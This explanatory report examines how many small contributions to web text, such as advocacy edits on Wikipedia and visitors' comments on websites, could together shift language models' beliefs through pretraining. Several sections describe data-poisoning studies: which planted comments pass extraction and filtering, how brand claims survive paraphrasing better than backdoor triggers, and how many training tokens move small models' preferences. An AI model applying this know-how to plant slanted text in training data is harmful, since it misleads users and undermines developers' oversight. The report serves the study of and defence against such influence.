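# How Many Small Influences on Training Data Could Add Up to a Shift in Language Models

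## How text from many sources shapes a language model

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web, to predict words. Almost anyone can add to the web, and governments, companies, advocates and hobbyists do so every day. Some now write partly with language models in mind. One more page among billions usually has no visible effect on a model. Could thousands of such contributions, each harmless and far too small to matter alone, together change what a popular model presents as true or tends to favour?

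Part of the answer lies in the route that text takes from page to model, because most text never completes it.

### From a web page to an answer

Suppose a gardener writes on her blog that tomatoes grow better in peat-free compost than in peat. Before a model can learn from that sentence, a crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies them) has to find it. Many developers rely on the crawler run by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives its copies away. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's archive holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, including 0.7 billion addresses that the crawler had never visited before. This is still only a sample of the web. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, who calls the idea that it contains the entire web "absolutely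 not true". The crawler gives priority to sites closely linked to the rest of the web, and some hosting services block AI crawlers by default without the site owner noticing, as Burns (2026) explains in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*. An obscure gardening blog may therefore never be included.

The next step is curation, which decides which crawled text enters the pretraining corpus, the text from which the model first learns. It involves extraction, filtering, deduplication and weighting. Commercial developers mostly don't disclose how they do this, but the Allen Institute for AI describes the full process for its own models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Filtering for spam, adult content, unusual length, internal repetition and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and deduplication reduced these to 9.7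 billion. Losses on that scale look normal. In a second web corpus, *CuraWeb* (2026), removing exact copies alone reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

Deduplication is fairly good at removing copied text, but it removes almost none of the text in which people independently make the same point. The Olmo team removed identical documents, then near-identical ones, then most repeats of any passage of 500 bytes or more, which is roughly a paragraph. If a thousand gardeners paste the same paragraph onto a thousand sites, the corpus may end up with a copy or two, but this step does not remove posts in which they make the same point in their own words.

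The text that survives does not all count equally. Ettinger and colleagues sorted it into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, using scores from a small classifier trained to give higher scores to text resembling plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations. In one of their examples, the bottom 40 percent of a topic is left out and the top 5 percent appears seven times. The gardener's post might count seven times or not at all, depending on how it is written. The classifier also scores whole documents. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that such filters do not separate a page's main text from what visitors have added, so a sentence is kept or dropped with the rest of its page.

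Then the developers pretrain the model. They show it the corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Olmo 3's main pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1 percent of them from general web pages. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04 percent. Wikipedia's total contribution is larger, because its text is used again in a different form in a shorter second stage of 100 billion tokens, where the developers concentrate the text they think most useful. Questions and answers that they generated from Wikipedia make up 3 percent of this stage, which is more tokens than the encyclopedia itself contributed to the first. Another 5.9 percent comes from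 Reddit threads turned into flashcards.

This training produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers turn it into one through post-training. They train it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and then reward good answers. This can weaken leanings that the model picked up earlier. When somebody asks about tomatoes, the model generates a reply one token at a time from its probabilities. It usually has no stored copy of the gardener's sentence, and any effect the sentence had is a tiny adjustment spread over billions of parameters.

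Chatbots can also take a shorter route, called retrieval: the system looks up web pages at the moment of the question and puts them in front of the model, without changing the model. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, treat training and retrieval as two distinct pipelines, and OpenAI runs different crawlers for them. Its GPTBot collects text that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot serves search, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's request calls for it. A site owner can admit the search crawler and refuse the training one. (Where an owner admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the separation is not perfect in practice.)

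Changes in what a chatbot retrieves can affect its answers much faster than changes in its training data. Klonick and DiResta cite an analytics company's finding that Reddit's share of the sources in ChatGPT's search answers fell from 3.83 percent to about half a percent within days in August 2026. Training the larger Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days. A retrieved page affects the answers that draw on it until the search system stops selecting it. Training text influences the model until somebody trains it again, and affects even answers the chatbot gives without searching.

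### Nudges, drift and poisoning

Here, a *nudge* is a small contribution of text by one actor that favours some claim, framing or attitude. The gardener's post is a nudge even if she has never heard of language models. *Aggregate drift* is a systematic change in a model's beliefs or values that many nudges produce together.

In this report, a *belief* is a model's measured preference for one claim over a competing claim. For example, a researcher can give the model the incomplete sentence "Tomatoes grow better in" and compare the probabilities of "peat-free compost" and "peat". A *value* is a stable tendency to favour some outcomes or attitudes over others across many prompts. Neither term implies anything about inner experience. One pro-environment answer about compost is very weak evidence of a value, but if the model also puts the environment ahead of cost when people ask about flights,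 heating and dinner, the pattern begins to look like one.

*Poisoning* means adding text to training data to change a model's behaviour against its developer's wishes. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), likewise defines it as an attack in which an adversary interferes with training. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. For example, a model with a backdoor might give sound gardening advice unless the question contains some odd string of characters.

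Most nudges are not attacks. The gardener is writing for other gardeners. A compost company might publish the same claim because it wants chatbots to repeat it, and it can get help from Burns's guide for marketers, which tells them that "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." The company is deliberately trying to influence models, but it does so openly and may believe what it publishes. Whether this counts as poisoning depends on what the developer would object to, which outsiders often cannot tell. Training adjusts the parameters in the same way whatever the writer intended, so defining the problem in terms of attackers leaves out most of the text that could cause it.

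Developers also influence what language models say. Klonick and DiResta describe how companies' routine decisions about which sources to retrieve and which datasets to buy are each defensible but together change what the public hears.

### When small contributions add up

A contribution to training data can be measured by its *corpus share*, the fraction of all training tokens that comes from it, or by its *topic share*, the fraction of the text on one subject that comes from it. The two can differ greatly. For example, a thousand 500-token posts about peat-free compost would make up about one token in twelve million in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. But if that corpus held only five million tokens on compost for tomatoes, the same posts would be a tenth of the text on that subject.

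Topic share should matter because training tries to reduce a model's average error. If a fraction *q* of the relevant passages favour peat-free compost and the rest favour peat, and the model gives the peat-free claim probability *p*, that error is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A model that learned this one fact perfectly and had no other information would therefore reproduce the proportions in its training data. Real models have other information, including the style of a source and how well a claim fits with other facts, so topic share is only a first estimate. Still, it suggests that subjects few people write about are more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues make the same observation about languages, since an attacker could more easily saturate the text of a language that has little text on the web. It also suggests caution about using backdoors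 as evidence. Nobody else writes about a nonsense trigger, so the attacker's topic share is close to 100 percent, while anyone arguing about compost shares the topic with many other writers.

Nudges can combine in at least four ways, and the same simplified model shows how the first three work.

Small influences on training data can add up. If 40 of 100 passages favour peat-free compost, adding 20 more in favour raises the share to 50 percent. Another 20 raise it only to 57 percent, because each new passage also enlarges the total, but the share keeps rising.

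Small influences on training data can cancel when writers push in opposite directions, but evenly split new text can still change the overall balance. If 90 out of 100 passages favour a claim and each side adds 100 more, the share in favour drops from 90 percent to 63. A controversy with equal numbers on both sides can therefore unsettle a belief that the older text supported strongly.

Small influences on training data can have little visible effect until their combined effect passes a threshold. Suppose a chatbot always gives the more probable of two answers, one recommending peat and the other an alternative. It will still recommend peat when the probability of the alternative rises from 40 to 49 percent, but it will switch at 51 percent. Someone who checks only the answers would see no change for a long time and then a sudden one, even though the probability had been rising throughout.

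The remaining possibility is a change that nobody intended. Training adjusts the model for every token in a post, including those unrelated to its main claim. If people who recommend peat-free compost also tend to distrust large companies or write in a scolding tone, a model might pick up some of that distrust or tone along with the gardening advice. Counting claims about compost would not reveal this.

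The combined effect of many small nudges on a language model depends more on their direction than on their number. Suppose each nudge pushes the model by one unit. The squared length of the combined push is the sum of the squared individual lengths, plus a term for every pair of nudges that is positive where the two agree and negative where they oppose each other. If a thousand nudges point in random directions, the pair terms average out to zero, so the squared length is about 1,000 and the net push is its square root, about 32 units. If all thousand point the same way, the net push is 1,000 units. Writers pushing in random directions would need to produce about a million nudges to push as hard.

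Small influences rarely all push the same way, but a slight majority in one direction can be enough to produce a shift. Suppose each nudge pushes either for or against peat-free compost, and 55 writers in every 100 favour it. Among a thousand nudges, 550 push for it and 450 against, for a net push of 100, about three times what chance alone would typically produce. Among a million, the net push is 100,000, while the typical effect of chance is only 1,000. The net push grows in proportion to the number of nudges and the effect of chance grows with its square root, so with a 55–45 split the net push overtakes chance at around a hundred nudges.

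The main worry about harmless contributions is that small leans in the same direction could add up. People who read the same newspaper could have a 55–45 lean without conspiring, and so could companies that sell the same thing or writers who all draft with the same chatbot.

The example leaves out a lot. Real nudges have unequal effects, and a model that already predicts a sentence confidently learns little from seeing it again. The rest of the corpus also grows. Pushing a model's parameters in some direction is not the same as pushing an opinion, and formal results on several groups influencing one model at once are more complicated than the case of two opposing sides. The example shows why it matters how much a large set of contributions share a direction, but it can't be used to predict how far a given model would move.

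### One model under many products

A slant in a language model can carry over into the products and models built on it. NIST notes that developers commonly use a small number of foundation models (large models that others adapt) to support a wide range of applications. In January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced that Apple's next generation of models, which will help power the Siri assistant, would be based on Google's Gemini. Open models spread further because anybody can download and modify them. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that developers had made more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that the hosting site Hugging Face counts 151,448. Even by the lower count, one base model's leanings could appear in a great many other models, though further training may alter them.

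Developers also draw on a shared corpus. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents available for Olmo 3's pretraining and every document in two other well-known open corpora. The same gardening posts can therefore reach models from unconnected developers.

The arithmetic of random and aligned pushes applies here too. If a hundred advisers make unrelated mistakes, someone who consults several of them can often notice and correct for the mistakes, but if all hundred run on one model, asking a second adviser adds little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces this concern to 2021 work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan on institutions that all use the same algorithm, which makes their errors perfectly correlated. Raghavan has since argued for some restraint in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), where he and Hedden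 deny that reliance on a single algorithm is bad in itself and note that a single system can combine many different algorithms and perform at least as well as they did separately. They discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, but the point carries over in part. A shared model spreads corrections as efficiently as mistakes, but it removes the chance that errors in different products will offset each other.

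### No neutral corpus to drift from

"Drift" suggests that a model has left its proper position, but it is hard to say what that position would be for a training corpus. English makes up roughly 41 percent of a recent Common Crawl archive, by Burns's figure, which is far more than its share of the world's speakers, and the Olmo team then kept only the English pages. They set the proportions of different topics by training many small models on different mixtures and estimating which mixture would do best on a set of tests. The winning mixture sharply increased the share of science, mathematics and software. When they changed the tests, they got a different mixture. These are sensible ways to build a capable model, but none of them was meant to represent what people think. Klonick and DiResta concede that earlier gatekeepers such as newspapers, libraries and encyclopedias were not neutral either,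 though readers could at least see who was choosing the material.

Anyone who reports drift has to specify the baseline. A developer can compare a model with its predecessor, or train two copies that differ only in whether the corpus includes the contributions in question. Either comparison can reveal a difference, but not which version is better. The gardeners' posts, for example, may have spread a fad, or they may have corrected decades of advice from people who sold peat. Growing tomatoes can test a factual claim about gardening. There is no such test for a shift in values, so calling it harmful requires a further argument about whose judgement the model should follow.

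## A volunteer campaign on Wikipedia

An edit to Wikipedia that other editors leave in place will very probably end up in training data, whereas a crawler may never find an obscure blog. Developers include Wikipedia in nearly every major corpus, and many count it more than once. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) puts its weight at about three times normal in The Pile and two to five times normal in RedPajama and Dolma. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it is an obvious place for people with a cause to write.

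Their study concerns the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose coalition of volunteers who add sourced information about animal welfare to existing articles. The group has made 125 edits on 115 pages, including those on McDonald's, the American senator Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank. One edit describes a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from caged hens and an animal charity's later complaint that progress was slow. The researchers say the edits are factual, follow Wikipedia's rules and have survived ordinary editorial review. Each edit is a small influence, but unlike most collections of small influences, nearly all of them push in the same direction.

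Testing directly whether the edits changed a large model would require training it again without them, which would be enormously expensive. Brazilek and colleagues instead used data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which training documents most influenced a given output. They applied two such methods, TrackStar and MAGIC, and also ran a small training experiment.

### Comparing gradients with TrackStar

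For any piece of text, a researcher can calculate how a small change to each of a model's parameters would affect the model's ability to predict that text. The text's gradient is the list of these effects, with one number per parameter. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one should also make the model better at predicting the other. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues built TrackStar on this idea in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024).

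TrackStar starts from a trained model and calculates one gradient for the query and one for each candidate document. It divides every number in these gradients by its typical size, so that a few parameters with usually large gradients don't dominate the result. A list of eight billion numbers is too long to store for every document, so a random projection compresses it to 65,536 while roughly preserving which lists resemble each other. TrackStar then reduces the influence of features shared by all queries of the same kind, such as the wording of a question template. Finally, it scales each list to length one, multiplies the query's list by the document's, number by number, and adds up the products. A total of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The documents with the highest totals rank first.

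Chang and colleagues tried this on an eight-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training corpus. For about 5,400 facts, they trained the model for one extra step on each of the ten passages TrackStar ranked highest. The probability of the right answer rose more than 2.5 times as much as it did with passages from a keyword search. However, the keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. For example, the model correctly predicted that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. A high score can therefore reflect a shared name or format even when the passage doesn't support the fact.

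Brazilek and colleagues applied TrackStar to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. On 31 of the 115 pages, they found both an animal-welfare section and an ordinary section of similar length, such as a company's history, which gave them 36 matched pairs. They wrote 80 queries about animal welfare ("What is Supermarket D's animal welfare policy?") and 90 about other aspects of the same companies and people ("How many stores does Supermarket D have?"). For the welfare queries, welfare sections made up 68 percent of the five top-ranked documents, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For the other queries, they made up 52 percent, which is indistinguishable from chance.

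The pairing is good design because it rules out the explanation that the group just picked famous companies. The remaining result is fairly modest, though. A question about a supermarket's animal policy is more similar to a section about its eggs than to one about its store locations, and a keyword search would probably have favoured the same sections. TrackStar can also score any text, whether or not the model trained on it, so these scores cannot show that Llama learned anything from the edits.

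TrackStar is not very accurate at predicting the effects of removing documents, either. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), who describe the study's software library in *Bergson*, trained the small model GPT-2 on 400 different subsets of a dataset and compared the real results with the predictions of TrackStar and another method, MAGIC. The correlation was 0.18 for TrackStar and 0.98 for MAGIC.

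### Following influence backwards with MAGIC

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) addresses the more direct question of how the trained model would differ if a document had been missing. Each document is given a weight of 1, and a weight of 0 would leave it out. The trained model's loss on a query, meaning its prediction error, depends on these weights. For each document *i*, MAGIC calculates the rate *g*ᵢ at which the loss changes as that document's weight changes. Removing the document takes its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in the loss is −*g*ᵢ. A strongly negative *g*ᵢ marks a helpful document, since the loss would rise without it.

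The difficulty is that a document read early in training affects everything afterwards. MAGIC handles this by working through the training run in reverse:

1. It saves enough intermediate versions of the model during training to reconstruct every step.
2. It starts from the finished model and calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss on the query.
3. It goes back one step and calculates how much each document in that step's batch affected the loss through that update.
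4. It calculates how the parameters before that update affected the loss, and carries the result back to the previous step.
5. When it reaches the beginning, it adds up each document's contributions.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that MAGIC can predict the effect of removing any combination of documents from a single backward pass, because it adds their separate effects. It therefore cannot represent cases where two documents have an effect only in combination. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 percent of the training data of a two-billion-parameter model, they found a correlation of 0.97 between the predicted and actual results. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more of the data, up to 20 percent.

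MAGIC needs saved intermediate versions of a model, but Meta released only the final version of Llama. As Quirke and colleagues point out, researchers can therefore use MAGIC on Llama only for fine-tuning, a further round of training that they run themselves. For the Wikipedia study, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on 236 documents, half of them passages from the group's edits and half random passages from a standard collection of Wikipedia text. For both sets of queries, they repeated the run with the documents in five different orders, each determined by a random seed.

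With every seed, all ten of the most influential documents for the welfare queries were the group's edits. For the other queries, the edits took four to six of the top ten places. On average, a single edit lowered the loss on the welfare queries by only 0.003 to 0.004 more than a control passage did. On the other queries, this gap was 6 to 30 times smaller. Brazilek and colleagues describe this smaller gap as no effect, although it was statistically significant in four of the five runs.

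They also checked the scores by retraining without subsets of the documents. In all ten runs, MAGIC ranked five subsets in the right order. The paper gives a probability below 10⁻²³ for this result in each run, which can't be right, since five items fall into the correct order by chance one time in 120. Ten perfect orderings are still good evidence that the calculation worked, but they don't validate an estimate for the whole campaign. Removing all the edits would remove half the training data, far more than the share at which Ilyas and Engstrom found near-perfect accuracy.

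The most influential edits contained concrete, dated detail. The passage about the restaurant group's eggs ranked in the top ten with four of five seeds, and a supermarket's pledge to go cage-free by 2027 did so with at least three. Scorecard ratings and politicians' brief statements of position rarely ranked high. *Assert, don't describe*, a study of how the style of fine-tuning text affects models' views on animal welfare, instead recommends asserting a position in moral vocabulary over describing a scene neutrally. Both findings could be correct, since a dated pledge helps a model predict text about the company that made it, while a moral assertion may do more to change an attitude. If so, the neutral style that Wikipedia requires would limit how far such edits can shift a model's values.

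### Training on the edits alone

In the third experiment, which did not use attribution, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the group's passages and another on the control passages, then measured each copy's perplexity on both kinds of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is in effect choosing among, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity on welfare text | Perplexity on control text |
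|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.2 1B | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the group's edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on control passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The headline result is a 32 percent reduction, to 8.4 from the control copy's 12.4. The reduction is 29 percent when measured against the original model, because training on unrelated passages made the control copy slightly worse at welfare text.

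In their abstract, Brazilek and colleagues call this welfare text "held-out", which would mean that the model had not trained on it. Their methods section describes no such split. They trained models on the two sets of passages and then tested how well each model predicted both sets, so some of the improvement may come from memorizing particular sentences. Still, this is the only one of the three experiments that directly compares models trained with and without the campaign's text, and the difference is large.

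### From better prediction to different answers

The study gives good evidence that training a small model on text about animal welfare makes it better at predicting such text, but much weaker evidence that the volunteers changed any model's opinions.

The controls were all about other subjects, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the group's framing from the effect of its subject. An egg producer's press release about the same cages might have ranked just as high. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a comparison with other writers' texts about animal welfare.

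A lower loss also doesn't show the direction of any change in a model's views. An article arguing that caged hens are content would teach a model many of the same words and company names, so it could lower the loss too. The sample queries in the paper are questions and search phrases without answers, so part of the effect may be only that the questions became easier to predict.

Brazilek and colleagues did not measure beliefs or values, and they list the gap between prediction and what a chatbot says as a limitation. Yet they open their abstract by asking whether volunteers can shape how AI systems discuss animal welfare, and they answer yes. A summary on the forum LessWrong makes a stronger claim in its title, *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, but it reports the same three experiments and no additional test of values. It also describes the training documents as 118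 edited articles, when they were 118 edited passages from 108 pages.

The campaign's effect could be tested with a set of 26 questions that Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) released in *Alignment midtraining for animals* to measure how a model reasons about animals. They used the questions on a model trained with 3,000 synthetic documents. That work does not test the campaign, because the researchers produced the documents for the purpose and the documents far outnumbered the Wikipedia edits. Putting the same questions to two models whose ordinary training corpora differed only in the group's edits would come much closer to showing whether the edits affect a model.

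The largest gap between the fine-tuning runs and the training of a leading model is the proportion of campaign text. In the runs, half of the documents came from the campaign, as did nearly everything about animal welfare. Brazilek and colleagues argue that a leading model's corpus would dilute the effect only two to five times, but their calculation starts from the size of Llama's original pretraining corpus, not from the 236 documents they used to measure the effect. Their conclusion that the 125 edits "have already shaped" the leading models is therefore a conjecture. Those models have very probably trained on some of the edits, but nobody has measured the result.

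The researchers also have an interest in the outcome, which they disclose in general terms. Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which describes its work in *Compassion in Machine Learning* as generating training data to make future AI systems consider the welfare of non-humans. These ties are a good reason to want someone else to replicate the results, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

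### Participation or unaccountable influence

Organised editing of Wikipedia is much older than chatbots. Amnesty UK's *BRAVE:Edit* openly invites supporters to an event to add and update profiles, and gives them instructions. The collective Art+Feminism has held similar events since 2014, some with as many as 600 people. Its founders defended the practice in Huck's *Why hundreds of activists are mass-editing Wikipedia this weekend* by saying that Wikipedia "belongs to all of us". People who care about a subject are often the only ones willing to look up the sources, and a true, well-sourced paragraph is useful whoever wrote it. One defender of the animal campaign, commenting on LessWrong, cited the Wikipedia page for a British farm-certification scheme. The page documents abuse on certified farms, and the commenter argued that it would be less representative without those passages.

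Critics see advocates using a trusted reference work to reach people without their knowledge. Another LessWrong commenter objected that Wikipedia is not meant to be a propaganda tool. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Wikipedia donations go toward paying liberal activists to rewrite articles* reports that the foundation behind Wikipedia gave Art+Feminism roughly $405,000 between 2024 and 2025, and accuses such groups of trying to exploit the encyclopedia's influence on AI models. A chatbot's answer about a supermarket doesn't come with the kind of edit history that lets Wikipedia readers check who added what.

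Wikipedia's policy on what Wikipedia is not bars editors from using the site for "Advocacy, propaganda, or recruitment of any kind", even for noncommercial causes. A fact's truth alone does not justify including it, and editors must also give it appropriate weight. They may, however, describe a controversy in neutral language from reliable sources, which is what the group says it does. The individual edits may well comply with the policy, but a plan to make hundreds more in order to influence language models would be harder to reconcile with it.

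A separate rule forbids recruiting people to sway Wikipedia's decisions. The LessWrong commenters disagreed about whether it could apply to the animal campaign. One argued that it covers packing a dispute or a vote, not inviting newcomers to a constructive project. In 2026, editors banned Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger after he tried to recruit his followers to help change the site's rules on representing different viewpoints. Britta Gustafson, a longtime editor, wrote on Techdirt that his proposal was not itself an offence, but that his approach broke rules meant to keep discussions fair. She also said that less prominent articles don't consistently get close attention, which leaves advocates with real gaps to fill and fewer people checking their edits.

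Editors mostly judge page by page how much space a topic deserves. They may reasonably decide that a paragraph about hens isn't too long for an article on a supermarket. But the same decision on 115 pages could leave the encyclopedia with far more about hens than about, for example, shelf stackers' pay. A reader of one of those pages would hardly notice the imbalance, whereas a model trains on all of them.

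## Comments posted across the web

Wikipedia is a single site, and its editors check at least some of what people add. Most training text comes from the rest of the web, where many blogs and news sites let visitors comment on articles. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated how often such comments reach a training corpus. They also tested how training on the kind of text someone might post in them affects small models.

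The researchers had attackers in mind, but most of what they measured applies equally to sincere commenters. A gardener who praises peat-free compost in comments on forty other people's posts is spreading small influences in the same way.

### From the comment box to the corpus

Graf and colleagues call their estimate HalfLife. It multiplies the probability that a page takes comments (3.4 percent), the probability that a comment on such a page survives text extraction (71.9 percent), and the probability that the page then survives filtering (5.5 percent):

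0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13 percent of crawled pages could therefore add a visitor's comment to the corpus. Once a comment is posted on an open page, it only has to pass the extraction and filtering steps. Multiplying the pass rates for those steps gives it about a 4 percent chance of reaching the corpus.

The 3.4 percent comes from a sample of a December 2025 Common Crawl archive. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on about 373,000 pages, but only about 84,000 of these let people post without an account. They looked for comment forms in saved copies of the pages, so they may have counted some sites that block automated posting. A site's owner can also delete a comment before the crawler arrives.

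Text extractors remove menus, banners and similar page elements and keep what looks like the main text, and a software setting determines whether that includes comments. The documentation for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, which Graf and colleagues used, lists such an option, and Trafilatura, also a popular extractor, includes comments by default. Resiliparse is also rather permissive. In the benchmark *WCXB* (2026), it kept 74.5 percent of the passages that an extractor should keep and 22.8 percent of the unwanted ones, compared with 69.5 and 6.6 percent for Trafilatura. The 71.9 percent figure therefore mostly describes one tool with one configuration. Developers could remove all comments, as Graf and colleagues suggest, but they would lose the main content of forum threads.

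The choice of extractor even affects which pages remain after filtering. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) applied the same filters to the output of three extractors. Of all the pages that survived, 61 percent did so with only one extractor.

The HalfLife estimate uses Olmo 3's filters. These evaluate whole pages, so a comment's wording makes little difference to whether it gets through. Graf and colleagues revised their test comments over several rounds based on which ones had passed, but survival did not improve significantly. The filters also don't check facts, and a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every step.

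Newer curation methods may judge comments separately from the pages they appear on. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced both the extractor and the filter rules with one small language model that can delete single lines from a page and keep the rest. Such a model could drop a comment that page-level filters would have let through with a good article, or keep a comment from a page they would have discarded.

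The 0.13 percent is about twice Wikipedia's share of documents in the Olmo 3 collection, which is 0.067 percent according to figures from Ettinger and colleagues. This comparison understates the reach of comments, because the 0.13 percent is a share of all crawled pages, while Wikipedia's is a share of the documents left after filtering. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion crawled documents, and 0.13 percent of those is about 340 million. That would be 3.5 percent of the web documents they kept, or about fifty times the number of Wikipedia documents.

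That calculation is rough because it applies rates from one recent crawl to a collection built from 104 earlier crawls. It also counts places where a comment could end up, not actual comments, and a comment is usually a small part of its page. Wikipedia still has much more text per page.

### Why advertisements don't get in

Graf and colleagues checked whether someone could also get a sentence into Common Crawl's copies of thousands of sites by buying programmatic advertisements, which an outside network places on pages through an automated auction. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages, and almost 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders. The auction takes place only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

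They then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run the code. Most of the slots filled, but about three quarters of them held an embedded page whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page, so the crawler could not read the advertisement. Another 5.6 percent contained readable text, none of it written by advertisers. About two thirds of this text was topic suggestions generated by Google, and the rest was stray code.

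Advertisements are missing from the corpus because of how browsers and auctions work, not because anybody judged them to be poor training text. The finding doesn't extend to sponsored articles, which Graf and colleagues left out because the site's owner chooses and approves them. If a company pays for an article about its compost, that article is probably about as likely to reach the corpus as any other on the site.

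### What rewriting preserves

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose and train on the result, a step that the HalfLife product leaves out. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, made for a model trained on 17 trillion tokens in total. The open dataset FinePhrase, introduced in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), contains another 486 billion tokens.

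Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives paraphrasing. They took several hundred documents that had passed all the filters, added different kinds of text, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2 percent of the documents, and a nonsense trigger word of the kind a backdoor depends on survived in 6.7 percent. But a claim in ordinary prose that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3 percent.

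Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against the strangest forms of poisoning but poorly against nudges, because a paraphrase is supposed to change the wording and keep the meaning, and a nudge lies entirely in the meaning.

How much of what commenters claim survives probably depends on the model that rewrites the page. Yu and colleagues, for example, trained their rewriting model on the output of a system that had been trained to stay faithful to the source page. Developers want faithful rewriting because errors make bad training data, but faithful rewriting also preserves more of the commenters' claims.

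When a rewriter does change a claim, the new version may be stronger. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) reports an audit of 501 rewritten medical texts, in which the rewriter sometimes turned a hedged statement into a confident one and in one case reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline. Similarly, a gardener's remark that peat-free compost "might be slightly better" could enter a corpus as a plain statement that it is better.

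Rewriters may also change some claims more than others. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise pairs of documents that were identical except for their central claim. When the claim contradicted something the model treated as established, the model often softened it, corrected it or refused to summarise it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, reported such claims faithfully only 66.7 percent of the time. On political, moral and other subjective matters, every model was faithful at least 86.6 percent of the time when asked only for a summary. Summarising isn't the same task as paraphrasing, but if the pattern carries over, rewriting would weaken many plain falsehoods but barely change opinions on contested questions, which are the nudges most likely to affect a model's values.

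### What the text did to the models

Graf and colleagues used brand claims in their training experiment because these survived rewriting much better than artificial strings. They adapted the design from *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, in which Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models on invented conversations that always favoured one product over another. To measure the result, Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives to two opposite answers, such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and the same sentence with the names swapped. This comparison can detect a belief without a trigger.

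Graf and colleagues trained models on text containing passages that favoured one name in a pair. The pairs were Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. In one passage, somebody asks which car is better on rough roads, and the reply recommends the Citroen. The models came in five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the passages made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of all training tokens. The researchers compared each model with a base model of the same size trained without these passages. The base models chose the favoured name 52 to 55 percent of the time, close to chance.

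The table shows the average increase across the three pairs, in percentage points, for the base models and for the same models after instruction tuning (a form of post-training on example conversations).

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150M | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
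| 260M | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709M | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

In the base models, the effects of small passages pushing in the same direction did add up, but with sharply diminishing returns. In the 1.3B model, using a hundred times as much text raised the effect from 11.2 points to 19.0, and nearly all of that increase came with the first tenfold step. The smallest amount of text affected larger models much more than smaller ones, but model size made almost no difference at the largest amount.

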